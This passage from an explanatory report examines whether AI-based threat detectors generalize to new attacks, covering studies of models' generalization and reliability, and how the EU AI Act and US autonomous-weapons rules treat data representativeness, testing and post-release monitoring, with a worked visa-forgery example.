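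The tasks combined two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so moving three places turns FROG into IURJ. The second rearranges the letters, for instance turning FROG into GFRO. Doing both gives JIUR. The researchers trained models on some combinations and tested them on others, and separately changed the length of the strings and the wording of the prompts.

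The models were almost perfect on combinations of operations from training but almost always failed on new ones, even when training had included both operations in other combinations. They also did worse on unfamiliar lengths and formats. Some of their written steps read well but did not lead logically to the answer. A few examples of a new combination quickly improved performance, so the models were capable of the task but had not learned it from the original data.

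This is direct evidence that writing out steps does not by itself let a model go beyond its training distribution. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and have been trained to combine ideas in many subjects. The letter models also could not test an answer and try again, whereas a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can. Models do not always fail on new combinations, since Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP could match captions to unseen combinations of familiar objects. Frontier models can probably still explain a wrong answer fluently, so a fluent explanation of why a file is harmless does not show that the verdict is right.

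### A proof absent from every training set

Benchmark designers can never be sure that the training data contained no similar puzzle. Unsolved mathematical problems partly avoid this difficulty, because no training set can contain a proof that nobody has found.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the day after its release.

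A model can therefore help produce a correct and important result that was not in its training data. The data did contain a great deal of relevant mathematics, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof does not show how far Claude would have got alone or with less background material. The proof also does not establish a success rate, because it does not include failed attempts at other problems.

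According to the ARC Prize Foundation, current reasoning models can automate work when the underlying model knows enough about the subject and something provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions. With a new threat, the model may know little about the technique, and it may take months to find out whether a file it judged safe was malicious.

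Results are weaker on tasks that lack exact feedback. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

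Many new attacks reuse old methods, so reusing ideas need not be a weakness in a detector. It becomes one when an attack depends on an idea that defenders have not described. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation is planning a fourth benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Being right every time

Failed attempts to prove a theorem do not matter once one proof is correct, but a defender who misses a single attack may suffer a breach.

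*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

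The drop shows that the errors were not confined to a fixed set of questions. If a model always failed on the same 3% and always succeeded on the rest, its consistent score would still be 97%. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, five tries would reduce the score to

0.97⁵ ≈ 86%.

The real errors probably lie between these extremes, with some questions much less reliable than others.

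The same uncertainty applies to a detector that catches 97% of attacks in a single-try test. It might always miss 3% of attack types and catch the rest however they are worded. Or it might have a 3% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 50 variants would then have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of getting at least one through. The single-try average is the same in both cases. Testers can tell them apart with a consistent score, by preparing several variants of each attack and counting it as caught only when the detector flags them all.

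The 86% figure alone does not predict performance on attacks, because the exam consists of ordinary questions and nobody was searching for the variants that each model would fail. An attacker who can try variants against a copy of the detector would search for the ones it misses, so even a consistent score may overstate how well the detector would perform against attacks.

Running the detector several times on each case, and raising an alarm if any run flags it, would catch some of the attacks that the detector misses only some of the time. But the false alarms would add up, as they do when a DNA supplier combines several screening models. The extra runs would not help with an attack that the detector misses every time.

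## Rules that require representative data

Organizations that buy a detector can seldom test it this thoroughly, so they rely partly on laws about how developers build and check such systems. The best-known legal requirement for representative data is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), or standalone systems for listed purposes, such as policing and border control (Annex III).

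### What Article 10 requires

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and the data must reflect the system's geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting as far as the purpose requires. If a system doesn't learn from data, these requirements apply only to its test data.

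The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative" or set a numerical threshold for it. The phrase could mean that the data must match the proportions of the population, or that it must cover every relevant kind of case. Because Article 10 ties sufficiency to the system's intended purpose, coverage is probably the better reading for a detector of rare threats. Developers may also combine datasets to meet the standard, so one whose visa records include only two forgeries from a small country could add a separate collection of forgeries from that country.

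The Commission's plain-language summary of the article omits the qualifications and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary has no legal force, but a buyer who reads only it could expect more than the law requires.

Developers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and determine how to address them. This can help with rare threats but not new ones. For instance, a developer can ask forensic laboratories which forgery methods they know of and check which are missing from the data.

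### Which security systems are high-risk

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. If a police force uses a military system for ordinary police work, the exclusion does not cover that use.

Annex III includes policing, borders and critical infrastructure, but its entries are narrow:

| System | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
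| Deepfake detector that police use to assess evidence in a criminal case | Yes |
| Deepfake detector that a newspaper uses to check videos | No |
| System that assesses the security risk a traveler poses | Yes |
| System that only verifies travel documents | Generally no |
| Safety system that monitors pressure in a public water supply | Yes |
| Malware detector that protects the water company's computers | No, if its only purpose is cybersecurity |
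| Bank's detector for payment fraud | Generally no |

Article 10 therefore does not apply to most developers of malware detectors, vulnerability finders or DNA-screening software. Even a listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs a narrow task and does not materially influence decisions.

### Duties that cover performance in use

Article 15 of the Act requires a system to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Robustness means resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attackers who tamper with training data or design inputs that cause mistakes. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

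A new forgery method could be relevant to either requirement. Designing documents to fool the detector resembles an attack on the system, while switching to a better image generator looks more like a change in the system's surroundings. In both cases, it is unclear how large a drop in detection would breach Article 15, because the Act gives no figure for "appropriate" or "consistent" and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

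Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. *Post Market Monitoring*, a guide from the compliance company Standard Intelligence, describes this as the way to detect gradual drift and problems that nobody anticipated during development. Much of the information has to come from deployers, the organizations that use the system. Law-enforcement deployers do not have to share sensitive operational data, which might include details of the forgeries they have found. This exemption protects investigations but may leave the provider without the examples it needs for retraining.

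### Delayed dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products.

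The delay occurred partly because companies needed technical standards to turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is responsible for these standards. Its work includes Article 10, which Davenport, the convenor of one of its working groups, discussed in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). The standards were still forthcoming in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company that follows it complies with the corresponding duties. Until then, developers have no officially recognized test for whether data are sufficiently representative.

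The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. The Council and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standard on data quality is late. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first systems must comply three months after that deadline.

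### A forgery detector six months after release

Suppose that in March 2028 a company releases a detector that screens visa applications for forged photographs and supporting documents. A border agency uses it to decide which applications need a closer look. The detector is high-risk because it assesses the reliability of evidence in visa applications.

The company's data cover every country of origin and every forgery method known to specialists at the end of 2027. In testing, the detector catches 92% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine applications. The Act allows the company to assess its own compliance for this kind of system, and the company correctly concludes that the data satisfy Article 10.

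By September, forgers have adopted a new method. The agency still receives 100,000 applications a month, and 1,000 of them contain forgeries, but 100 of these forgeries now use the new method. The detector catches only five of those 100.

| Monthly results | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries by known methods caught | 920 of 1,000 | 828 of 900 |
| Forgeries by the new method caught | – | 5 of 100 |
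| Share of all forgeries caught | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Total alerts, including false alarms | 2,900 | 2,813 |

The number of alerts has fallen by only 3%, so the agency probably won't notice a problem from that alone. Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal it if examiners also checked applications that the detector had passed. If they checked 1,000 of these at random each month, they would have about a 62% chance of including at least one forgery made by the new method, and about a 95% chance over three months. They would also have to recognize the forgery.

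The main duties change as the problem develops:

| Stage | Company | Border agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Meet the data requirements (Article 10) and the performance requirements (Article 15) | – |
| In use | Collect and analyze performance data (Article 72) | Monitor the system and inform the company where relevant (Article 26) |
| After someone discovers the failure | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system if it no longer complies (Article 20) | Suspend use and notify the company and regulator if use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 26) |
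| Retraining | Ensure that the new data meet Article 10, and reassess the system if the change is substantial | Resume or continue monitoring |

The new method does not retroactively make the March data unlawful. The detector's compliance in September depends mostly on whether the fall from 92.0% to 83.3% breaches Article 15. The company can avoid a complete reassessment for some updates if it planned them in the original assessment, so it has a reason to plan for retraining before release.

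A missed forgery is probably not a "serious incident" that the company must report to regulators. That category covers outcomes such as death, major damage and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a hasty fix could cause such a breach. If the company lowers the detector's threshold and the detector then flags many genuine documents from one country, that could be unlawful discrimination.

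Cuatrecasas explains that if the company had released the detector before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules would generally apply only if its design later changed significantly. However, the 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. Which duties apply, and when, could therefore depend on whether retraining on new forgeries counts as a significant design change.

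### Testing weapons against adversaries who adapt

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), addresses the problem by requiring testing rather than representative training data. It covers US weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of decoys, jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations.

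Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI-based weapon with new data. Before the military uses an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use. If the expected countermeasures later change enough to fall outside the original approval, the modified weapon needs a new senior review. A similar rule for visa screening could make a new forgery method reason enough for a review. Under the EU rules, the company must correct its detector only once it has reason to believe that the detector no longer complies.

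The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically, and testers can only try countermeasures they have thought of. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons still need testing, but they are exempt from this review. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, militaries restrict some weapons capable of full autonomy to semi-autonomous use through doctrine and policy alone. A new countermeasure would not trigger senior review of these weapons. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it does not cover military malware detectors. The EU Act excludes them too.

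The US government is now revising the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended operating conditions. This definition goes further than Article 10, which bases its data requirements on the system's intended purpose and setting.

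But the memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI. In a letter a week later, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid revision and asked what would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version.

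### Fairness and readiness for new threats

The strongest reason to require representative data is that average results can hide poor performance for particular groups or places. Suppose the visa detector wrongly flags 1.6% of genuine applications from most countries, but 10% from a few countries that together supply 5% of applicants. Its overall false positive rate is still about 2%. According to Recital 67 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), good data should help systems work safely and avoid unlawful discrimination. A developer with enough genuine documents from each country can find the disparity before release. The Omnibus makes some of these checks easier by expanding the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

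Requiring data to fit the setting can also improve ordinary threat detection. A developer who examines where the data came from and how they differ from the cases the detector handles in use is more likely to find a shortcut like the app-store cue in Arp and colleagues' malware experiment.

The main objection is that buyers may mistake compliance with Article 10 for evidence that a system can handle new threats. In the visa example, the detector passed a fair test on varied, well-documented data and then missed 95% of forgeries made with the new method. If the border agency had reduced its manual checks because the detector complied with the law, the failure would also have been harder to discover.

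This objection applies to relying on Article 10 alone, since Articles 15 and 72 cover performance after release. But documenting where data came from is easier than proving that a detector will withstand future attacks, so companies and regulators may concentrate on the data. An agency choosing a detector could ask for its results on forgery methods that first appeared after the training data ended, much as malware researchers test old detectors on later files. Article 10 does not explicitly require such a test.
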